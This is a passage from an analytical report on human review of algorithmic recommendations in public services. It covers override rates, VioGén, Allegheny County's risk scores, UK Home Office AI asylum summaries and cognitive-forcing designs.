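The office can use the seeded-error test to learn which of these signs to take seriously, because it knows which errors officials missed. Suppose they missed errors in 18 files. If they never opened the relevant page in 15 of those files, a live log of unopened pages is a useful warning. If they did open it in most of them, the office should look for a different cause.

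### Why an override rate alone proves little

Managers often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials depart from, as proof of real review. It depends on three things:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

An accurate system with careful officials can have the same override rate as a poor system with inattentive ones. The table shows 1,000 recommendations from each system, in a case where officials reject only incorrect ones.

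| | Accurate system, careful officials | Poor system, inattentive officials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors caught | 18 (90%) | 18 (9%) |
| Errors missed | 2 | 182 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Officials who override 15% of recommendations may be correcting a bad system or overruling a good one when it is right. A target for overrides would make the rate even harder to interpret, since officials could meet it by rejecting borderline recommendations at random.

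The override rate is more useful when combined with a test. Officials who rejected 10% of correct recommendations in the seeded-error test would override roughly 10% or more of live recommendations if they worked the same way. If the live rate is 1.8%, they are not working as they did in the test, and the office cannot assume that they catch 70% of errors in ordinary cases.

### Overrides in Poland, Spain and Allegheny County

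The lowest of the well-known override rates comes from Polish job centres. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, cite labour ministry data showing that staff overrode 0.6% of the software's categories in the first half-year. Of the staff who used the system, 51.7% never corrected a result, and in 32% of the offices nobody did. The researchers think that corrections probably became more common later.

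It is hard to believe that the software was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, which would have made a rate of 0.6% unremarkable. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues obtained the scoring rules after a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to them in court. They found unreliable input data and a misapplied statistical model. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work, and the state audit office concluded that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination.

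A survey from 2019 helps to explain the low rate. Researchers asked one member of staff in each of 190 offices what they did when a result seemed wrong. Nine per cent never corrected it, 24% usually did not, and 18% always did. So a third usually or always left results they doubted uncorrected. If the catch rate is inferred from overrides, these people appear to have noticed nothing. More training in how the score worked would not have been enough, because staff also feared scrutiny and, AlgorithmWatch reports, lacked time. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional role and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it.

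Appeals could not make up for this because the law gave unemployed people no way to request a different category. Poland's constitutional court criticised that omission, and in 2018 it ruled against the system because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the profiling used. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software gives a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, found that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. According to Eticas's summary in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the level in the other 5%, and did so less often when they felt overworked.

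These findings need some caution because Eticas had no access to the police database and, as it acknowledges, the women and lawyers it consulted were not a representative sample. Interior ministry sources, quoted in another entry in the AI Incident Database, dismissed the audit for relying on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007. This objection is weaker because the ministry refused Eticas's offers to audit the system from the inside for free.

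Even an exact figure of 95% would not show whether the officers' review worked. About 8% of women whom the software rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm, according to New York Times figures in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). Some harm is expected even at low risk, so these are not error rates. To judge the officers, one would need to know whether they raised the level more often for women who later came to harm than for other women at the same original level. Even that comparison would be complicated, because the extra protection from a raised level may have prevented some of the harm. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked. Spain still uses VioGén but has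 overhauled it after the criticism, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025).

De-Arteaga and colleagues could make the comparison that is missing in Spain because a technical fault had given some families the wrong score. They studied Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where staff use the county's 1-to-20 risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. After the tool launched in August 2016, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of its inputs. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

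The highest scores carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated. They left 34% of all flagged calls uninvestigated, but 43% of those that the tool would not have flagged with the right data. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low and for 15% of the others.

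This is much better evidence of understanding than an override rate, because it shows that staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong. They still followed 57% of the wrong flags, though some of those calls may have deserved an investigation for other reasons. When the displayed score was too high but below the top range, their decisions showed no clear sign that they had noticed the error.

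De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did as well as they did, but they suggest likely reasons. Staff could still open the original records and had time to look at them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse. The tool showed no explanation, and the researchers are unsure whether one would have helped. A list of its inputs might have exposed the zeros, or persuaded staff that they no longer needed the original records. The county has fixed the faulty queries and kept the tool.

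A benefits office can use this method whenever it discovers a fault, without planting any errors. For example, if it buys better text-recognition software, it can rerun the past year's claims and find those where a newly readable page reverses the recommendation. It can then check whether officials had overridden those recommendations more often than others. If they had not, their review did nothing to protect claimants from that fault. Either way, the office will have a list of people like the woman with the 20-metre limit, and it should reopen their claims.

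## A worked case: AI summaries in UK asylum decisions

A benefits office can reopen old claims and pay what it owes, but someone wrongly refused asylum may already be back in the country they fled when the mistake is found, so the first review matters more. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers questions about policy on the claimant's country. Neither tool recommends whether to grant or refuse a claim, but both affect what the caseworker knows when deciding it.

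### What the caseworker sees

In the interview, the claimant describes what happened to them and what they fear if they return. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). ACS uses a language model to write a short summary of it. The tool became available to all caseworkers on 27 April 2026. APS, which became available to all of them in July 2025, works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask whether the police in a certain country protect women from violent relatives, and APS finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country policy notes. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

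Officially, the tools don't reduce how much caseworkers have to read. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible for asylum, says decision-makers must "read all evidence and case notes" before they decide. Those using APS must also open the full policy note. The tools should therefore save time only on getting an overview and finding the right passage.

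Suppose a woman says in answer to question 31 that the police searched her home, and in answer to question 140 that they came back and searched it again a month later. If the summary includes only the first search and her written statement describes both, a caseworker who relies on the summary might conclude that she had changed her story. This apparent inconsistency could damage her credibility, even though the software created it. A caseworker who checked her answer to question 31 would find that it matched the summary, and would have to read about a hundred more answers to learn about the second search.

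### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried ACS in two asylum offices and APS in two others. In each pilot it compared caseworkers who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
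| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Caseworkers recorded the details of their own cases. The Home Office chose the offices because they were available, and it warns that they may not represent other offices.

Before caseworkers saw any ACS summaries, technical specialists checked all of them and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. In the survey, six of the 26 users who replied (23%) said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. With so few replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 42%, even if the respondents were typical. The other 34 of the 60 users in that phase did not answer. Shortly before the rollout, the Home Office gave Parliament both percentages under the heading "Error Rates". The 23% measures users' confidence in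 summaries that had already passed a check, so only the 9% is an error rate.

The Home Office found no sign that ACS changed the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample from each group and upheld similar proportions, but the evaluation does not give the size of the sample. Even if they had reviewed all 429 logged cases and upheld about 80%, chance could have produced a gap of nine percentage points between the groups. The pilot was therefore too small to rule out a moderate fall in quality. The Home Office also interviewed 11 users to look for overreliance. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people who rely too much on a summary would probably give the same answer.

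### What the 23 minutes leave out

The Home Office describes the 23 minutes as a 32% saving, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without ACS and about 49 with it. At the reading speed and page length used for the benefit claim, a caseworker could read about 39 pages once in 49 minutes. A 50-page transcript would take 63 minutes, so a caseworker who finished one in 49 would have to read unusually fast or skip some of it. The evaluation does not give the average transcript length, which would help to show whether users read the transcripts in full.

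Ministers say both that ACS saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, an article in the newsletter Slow AI, objects that "the saving exists to the extent that the summary replaces the record". The suspicion is fair, but both claims could be true if the summary replaced only a second reading. Caseworkers may return to a transcript weeks after they first read it, and pilot users said the summary worked as a refresher. The Home Office could settle the question by timing first and later readings separately.

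The evaluation also does not say whether users' recorded times include checking the summary against the transcript. Specialists had already done some of that checking, and the 23-minute saving does not account for their time. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, the pilot saved no staff time.

That screening seems to have ended with the pilot. When an MP asked how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris described the duty to read all the evidence, the quality checks on interviews and decisions, and an inbox for reporting faults in APS. He mentioned no check on a summary before a caseworker uses it. The caseworker now has to do the specialists' screening as well, so the pilot's 23-minute figure cannot be applied to live use.

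Ministers used the figure anyway. Angela Eagle, then asylum minister, said on the day the evaluation came out that the tools meant "significant increases in productivity", and the government spoke of saving "44 years of time", as Byline Times (2025) reported. The evaluation was more cautious and called for a larger sample before anyone judged whether the tools were worth their cost. If managers have since added the promised hour per case (23 minutes plus 37) to caseworkers' targets, they have based a quota on an unmeasured saving, as the benefits department did when it cut its staff to 12.

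The output figures since the rollout do not show a gain. Open Rights Group's analysis, reported in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools may not be the cause. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. The Home Office would therefore have fewer claims to decide, and the remaining ones may be the hardest.

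### Failed summaries since the rollout

The day after ACS went live, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office's approach to evaluation and feedback was still "being set out". The department later said in response to a freedom of information request that its experts had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed.

The other 19 were presumably flagged for further attention, since Illingworth explains that summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review. The experts reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed. Open Rights Group therefore gives two failure rates, 22% at the first stage and 15% (30 of 203) at the second, and describes both as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

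If the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random, the 95% interval is about 17% to 28% for the first rate and 11% to 20% for the second. Neither Open Rights Group nor Illingworth reports how the Home Office picked them. The intervals allow only for chance, not for a skewed sample. The rates are too high if the experts concentrated on summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and too low if they concentrated on short, simple interviews.

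The comparison with the pilot is also uncertain because the experts may have marked differently. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Since the rollout, a summary fails if experts find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not make it fail. A summary that omitted the second police search could pass if it was otherwise accurate and the expert still found it useful. The 22% may therefore exclude some summaries with serious omissions and include some that were accurate but unhelpful. These figures are good evidence that poor summaries are common, but they do not reliably show that the tool has got worse.

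Open Rights Group also estimates that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July, but the share was probably higher. The group assumed 70,000 cases, or four months at the Home Office's average of 17,515 a month. ACS had run for only about three months by the end of July, and not every case the department handles in a month involves an interview. Free Movement, an immigration law website, counts 13,028 interviews in September 2025. Three months at that rate would produce about 39,000 summaries, and the 203 that experts checked would be 0.5% of them.

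The precision of the failure rate depends on the number of summaries checked, 203, and hardly at all on the share of all summaries they represent. The small share matters because it leaves caseworkers to check nearly all the summaries themselves. If 15% to 22% of 39,000 summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers received between about 5,800 and 8,600 unfit summaries. Illingworth reports that the inbox for reporting faults received seven messages in four months. As he points out, people rarely use voluntary channels, so the low number is not evidence that the summaries are good. But it does mean that the Home Office cannot rely on caseworkers to report bad summaries.

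There is no comparable failure rate for APS. Pilot users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries, and only two of the 39 survey respondents said they were not confident in APS's accuracy. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing APS. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. The Home Office revises its country notes as conditions change, so a tool could misreport the new notes even if it had summarised earlier versions correctly.

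These figures are all for a 2024 model, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. That test was small and covered a different subject, so it is weak evidence about asylum interviews. If the same pattern held for asylum summaries, caseworkers using a better model would still have to look for omissions, which take the longest to find.

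The Home Office may soon have to change models. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January 2027, but it describes the tools as using GPT-4, not GPT-4o, so the date may not apply to them. After any change of model, the department would need to measure the failure rate again.

### The Home Office's reply and its critics

In response to criticism of the tools, a Home Office spokesperson quoted by Bot Mutiny said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". Nothing published contradicts this, and it matters under UK data protection law. But the critics' main complaint is about what the caseworker sees. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a central point in the legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned is that both tools write new text instead of just indexing the original. A caseworker with full authority over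 the decision can still refuse the woman in the example because the summary left out the second search.

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). They concluded that the Home Office probably acts unlawfully by not telling claimants about the tools, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. They also warned that the Home Office may breach data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation and does not bind anyone, but claimants could use its arguments in court.

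Claimants may correct the record of their interviews, but Illingworth notes that they never see the summary. Turley wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. If the woman in the example were shown the summary, she could spot the missing police search in a minute, while a caseworker might need an hour.

Outsiders have had little chance to examine the tools. The Home Office withheld information about its evaluation of the pilots, and the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, found that it was entitled to do so under exemptions for the formulation of government policy and information given in confidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the regulator is now investigating the Home Office's separate refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received. Norris had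 told Parliament that caseworkers got "comprehensive training" on APS before its launch, but that there was no standard operating procedure for using it. The tools are also missing from the government's public register of algorithms, though the Home Office says it is completing the records retrospectively.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work in these areas, may examine the tools next. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspector's office would not confirm any topics, but said it was aware of concerns and pointed to its 2025 finding that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office has not announced a suspension, but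 says it will publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

### Reconstructing and checking a summary

An ACS summary should be easier to reconstruct than the score in the invented benefit claim, because the tool works from one document. But the Home Office has refused to publish the prompts and has released only redacted versions of its data protection impact assessments. It may keep full records internally, but the public evidence does not show that each case file contains the summary the caseworker saw. If OpenAI retires the model, the department will not be able to regenerate the summary, even approximately.

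In a July 2026 case, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. Bot Mutiny notes that it is unclear whether either tool was involved. With a stored record of every summary and every APS answer, an official could find out in minutes.

The explanation is weaker than it needed to be. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left references out to keep the tool technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. The Home Office said it could revisit this choice, but it is not clear whether the live version has references. If a summary makes 20 statements and a caseworker needs a minute to compare each with the passage it cites, checking them all takes 20 minutes. Without references, the caseworker may have to search the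 whole transcript, which takes 63 minutes if it is 50 pages long.

References would not reveal the second police search, but a list of the answers the summary did not use would let the caseworker read those first and reach question 140 much sooner. APS does better here, since it gives references and its users have to open the policy note anyway.

### Testing the caseworkers

The pilot could not show whether caseworkers notice a bad summary, because specialists had removed the bad ones they found, which made up 9% of the total. Those summaries would have been the most useful part of the trial, because the Home Office could have planted them in closed cases and counted how many the caseworkers noticed.

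In routine quality checks, assessors ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but Illingworth reports that the checks do not cover the summary itself. An assessor who sees a well-argued refusal cannot easily tell whether the caseworker read the transcript or only the summary, especially if the assessor doesn't compare the two.

The Home Office can still use the 45 failed summaries to measure how often caseworkers let a summary's mistakes through. For each one, it can ask someone who has not seen the summary to read the transcript and the decision letter, and then check whether the decision repeats the summary's mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a fault in Allegheny County's risk scores in much the same way. If ten of the 45 decisions repeated the mistake, caseworkers would have let through about 22% of the faults, with an interval of 13% to 36%. At an hour and a half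 per case, the work would take one person perhaps two weeks. The method works only for summaries that reached a caseworker before the decision, and it would miss mistakes that swayed the caseworker but did not appear in the letter.

To measure the effect of time, the Home Office would also need to run a test with deliberately planted errors, both with and without a time limit. In the meantime, it should check the refusals among the 45 cases first. If a refusal repeats a mistake from the summary, the Home Office can still reconsider the decision before removing the claimant from the country.

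## What to do when officials cannot follow the recommendation

If a seeded-error test shows that officials in the benefits office accept too many wrong recommendations, the remedy depends on the cause. Officials who miss an error even without a time limit may be unable to tell what produced the recommendation, or may have decided to accept it before they read the file. Officials who find the error in 20 minutes but not in 12 need more time or a quicker way to check.

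### Simplifying the recommendation or leaving it out

If officials cannot tell which fact decided a claim, the department can replace the model with a simpler one, such as the three-fact scorecard. The simpler model may make more mistakes, but the department should compare the two by how many wrong decisions reach claimants. Suppose a random forest gets 40 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and the scorecard gets 50 wrong. If officials catch half of the forest's errors and 70% of the scorecard's, 20 wrong decisions reach claimants with the forest and 15 with the scorecard. The department can measure the real catch rates and the false alarms by running the seeded-error test once with each model.

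The department can also limit the software to finding and quoting documents. For the invented claim, it would quote the assessor on page 22 and the doctor on page 14, and either quote the specialist on page 31 or warn that it could not read the page. The software gives no verdict, and an official can compare each quotation with its source. The choice of quotations can still mislead, so the official also needs the list of pages the software did not read.

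*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for withholding the AI's verdict. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this gap. In the benefits office, the software could display the question "How far does the specialist say the claimant can walk?" instead of "refuse".

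If officials understand the recommendation but check it too slowly, the screen should show each statement next to the page that supports it. Grouping similar cases may also save time. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs federal disability benefits, sorted appeals into small batches that raised similar issues so that staff would spend less time looking up rules. The SSA used this method only for a limited time, but the method appeared to reduce both processing time and the reworking of faulty cases.

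Benefits officials spend five minutes of each full review on the rule. If batching cut that to two, a review would take 17 minutes and the office could complete 254 a day instead of 216. But after ten similar refusals, the eleventh may look routine, so the department should include some test claims in the batches.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Officials who anchor on the recommendation can make their own decision before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, automatic judgement so that people think the case through. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

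*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of the forcing designs: they decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

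| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve, which implies that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right, by perhaps five points. A benefits office might accept that trade-off when the AI recommends refusing a claim, because following a wrong recommendation does the most harm in those cases.

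Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, although those differences were not significant. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a department should not choose a design by asking which one officials prefer. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* said professionals may tolerate the extra effort better than ordinary users.

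The designs can also slow people down. The waiting design added a fixed 30 seconds to each question, and answering first took 14 seconds longer in the alien puzzles when the clocks were on. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For other participants, the rates were 6% and 3%, and the difference was not significant.

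Later experiments show that people may abandon a correct first answer once they see the recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 members of the public read witness statements and judge whether defendants were guilty. In one case the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their verdict, only 43% were right. At the same step, 34% of the group that had seen the assessment first were right, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

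Experts can have the opposite problem and give an AI's advice too little weight. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 conditions in X-rays of dogs. Those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with it, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They took about three minutes an image, with no measurable difference from those who saw the AI's advice from the start, but they may have saved time by barely considering that advice. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

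Officials who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation lose some of the benefit of a good system. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it after making their own assessment. That difference was not significant, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped.

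Other forms of forcing have mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Participants had to find short paths and correct text, and a full explanation makes answers to such tasks easy to check.

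A benefits office that tries this remedy should store the official's first decision and ask for a reason if the official changes it. When the official and the software disagree, a second official can decide without knowing which proposal came from the software. If they disagree on 10% of 216 full reviews, the second opinions take about 440 minutes a day, which exceeds one official's daily working time.

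The office could also use the score without showing it to the official. The SSA built a model that estimated each claimant's chance of an award and moved likely awards up the queue. Glaze and colleagues report that the SSA did not share the estimates with the people deciding the cases, to avoid prejudicing them. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards when only 2.5% to 3% usually succeeded in full. The model was accurate enough to order a queue, but its estimates would have been poor advice on an individual claim.

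### Reviewing 216 claims fully

If these changes do not save enough time, the department can hire officials or lower the quota. Lowering the quota without hiring leaves 144 of the 360 daily claims waiting. A department that can neither hire nor let the queue grow could choose 216 claims for full review and let the software decide the rest, if the law allows it.

Suppose the software recommends 150 refusals and 210 awards. If the office prioritises claims by stakes, it reviews all 150 refusals, which takes 3,000 minutes, and uses the remaining 1,320 minutes to review 66 awards. The 144 unreviewed claims are all awards. A mistake among them may waste public money but does not leave a disabled person without support. The office should treat an award at a lower rate than the claimant asked for as a refusal.

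Choosing claims to review by uncertainty usually means picking those with scores closest to the threshold of 0.65. This works badly when the software has missed evidence. In the invented claim, if the software had missed the doctor's letter as well as page 31, the total would have been 1.30 and the score 0.79 instead of 0.71. The second mistake would have made the refusal look more certain and a review less likely. Unread pages and contradictions in the file should therefore count as uncertainty, whatever the score.

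Choosing claims at random gives each one a 60% chance of review and produces an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it may find fewer errors than a hurried review of every claim. Suppose 18 of the 360 recommendations are wrong. At the catch rates from the seeded-error test, 12-minute reviews of all 360 would find about 13 of the errors. Full reviews of a random 216 would include about 11 of the errors and find about ten. To find more errors than the short reviews, the office would have to choose 216 claims that included more than 14 of the 18 errors.

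The comparison changes if most errors are missed documents. Officials found only 40% of these in 12 minutes. If a full review finds 90% of them in the claims it covers, fully reviewing a random 60% of claims would find 54% of the total.

A sensible compromise is to choose most awards for review by stakes and some at random. Of the 66 reviews left for awards, the office could use ten on a random sample of those it would otherwise leave unchecked. The SSA has used such random checks on awards before paying them. It checked 1.6% of favourable hearing decisions in the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). At that rate, the office would check about two of its 144 remaining awards a day, which is enough to reveal a common fault over several months but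 would not protect people whose files were not checked.

The 144 awards are based on the software's recommendation alone, and the record and the letter should say so. Calling them reviewed would be false because no official opened those files. The 216 reviews may show that the software is usually right, but they cannot show whether it missed a page in a claim that no one reviewed. A false label would also hide the staff shortage from auditors and lead an appeal officer to believe that someone had weighed the evidence. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, spot checks do not make the unchecked decisions human ones, so a department without legal permission to automate them must hold the 144 claims until an official is free.

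A department that plans to reduce review over time, where the law allows, can announce the schedule in advance. For example, officials might approve each of the first 100 decisions, check decisions 101 to 500 after they take effect, and then check only a weekly sample. Claimants and auditors could then tell what kind of check a decision had received.

The office should set the error rate that permits each reduction in review, rather than loosen review merely because it has processed enough claims. If officials found no errors in 100 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, even if they had missed nothing. After 500 claims without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. The office should return to full review if errors increase or the model changes. It should loosen the review of refusals last, since a wrongly refused claimant may lose months of income.

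### Checking the official's draft

The department can also have the official decide and draft the reasons first, then use software to look for mistakes. The SSA does this with a system called Insight, which gives adjudicators "real-time alerts on potential quality issues" (SSA, 2024).

Insight picks out the findings and reasons in a written decision, combines them with data from the case system, and checks for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, it can compare an age rule cited in the decision with the claimant's date of birth. It does not decide any part of the case or propose a correction. Glaze and colleagues report that its screen displays a reminder for staff to treat an alert only as a starting point. Judges and decision writers use it on drafts, while analysts at the appeals level use it on decisions already issued.

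The best figures come from an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals level. Supervisors returned 12.6% of cases for quality problems when analysts had used Insight, and 21.5% when they had not. Users also recorded slightly more errors per case, 0.9 against 0.7 for non-users. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, so the more careful ones may have used it more. At the hearing level, the inspector general could not tell whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced the number of cases sent back on appeal, because the SSA had not collected the necessary data.

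Of 274 users who answered the inspector general's survey, 219 considered the alerts accurate. Only 82 said Insight made them faster, while 31 said it made them slower. One user explained that most alerts arrived after the decision was finished, so acting on them meant rewriting part of it. The SSA has continued to invest in this approach. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes an active project, begun in October 2024, to flag possible problems in the reasons for decisions.

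A tool that checks an official's draft removes the temptation to copy a verdict, but if it reads only the draft, it will miss mistakes that leave the draft consistent. An official who overlooked page 31, for example, could write a clear refusal based on the assessor's report. The benefits office would need a tool that also compared the draft with the file and warned, for instance, that the claim form names a specialist whom the draft never mentions. Officials may also take the absence of alerts as approval. One Insight user reported finding legal errors in a decision that the software had not flagged.

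### Giving the model to specialists

A specialist team can help caseworkers evaluate the model by measuring its error rate, changing one input at a time to see how the recommendation changes, and looking for groups that it treats unfairly. Caseworkers can then concentrate on the facts of each claim, such as whether the claimant can walk 50 metres.

The SSA's appeals office built such a team from lawyers with backgrounds in subjects such as statistics and computer science, and borrowed data scientists from elsewhere in the agency. Members also decided cases, so they knew the work their tools affected. The office eventually assigned about 6% of its staff to exploratory analysis, according to Glaze and colleagues. The same share of an office with 12 officials is less than one full-time post, so small departments would probably have to share a team.

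The SSA's analysts also studied why higher bodies sent cases back. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually worked. Some policies were unclear, and staff proposed new wording. Similarly, if officials miss specialist evidence because the guidance doesn't specify how much weight to give that evidence, the benefits office should rewrite the guidance before it buys a new model.

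Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly check a random sample of AI outputs for accuracy and fairness, which they say also helps an agency keep the expertise to do the task itself. The specialists who do this need the power to suspend the tool, and caseworkers need a quick way to report faults to them. Caseworkers still have a duty to look at the file themselves, because a model that is right 98% of the time may be wrong about the claim they are handling.

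### Is individual review worth keeping?

All these remedies assume that officials should review individual recommendations. Some scholars think the law requires too much of software, while others think it requires too much of people.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, ask whether people hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than one another. When an official refuses a claim, we accept reasons in ordinary terms, such as "the assessor's report was more recent", even though we cannot inspect the official's brain and people do not always know what influenced them. On this argument, software should have to give the same kind of practical reasons, and demanding a full account of its inner workings would be unfair.

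A department should compare the software with real officials, who also make mistakes. Martin and colleagues note that nearly half of refusals in the US food assistance programme in 2022 were either wrong decisions by people or lacked proper notice. The department should therefore include a group of officials working without AI in its seeded-error test. A higher standard for software can still be fair where the possible harm is greater and a stricter test is easy to run. A faulty model can affect all 360 claims a day, whereas one official's bad habit affects 30 at most. The department can also rerun a model with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an official's memory of a decision.

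Green doubts that people can reliably oversee algorithms, and he argues that legally requiring them to do so causes harm. The requirement makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt, and it lets agencies and suppliers blame junior staff when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to make a case before adoption, which would therefore have to cover the algorithm as well as the oversight. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or unsuited to the decision, adding a human reviewer should not make it acceptable.

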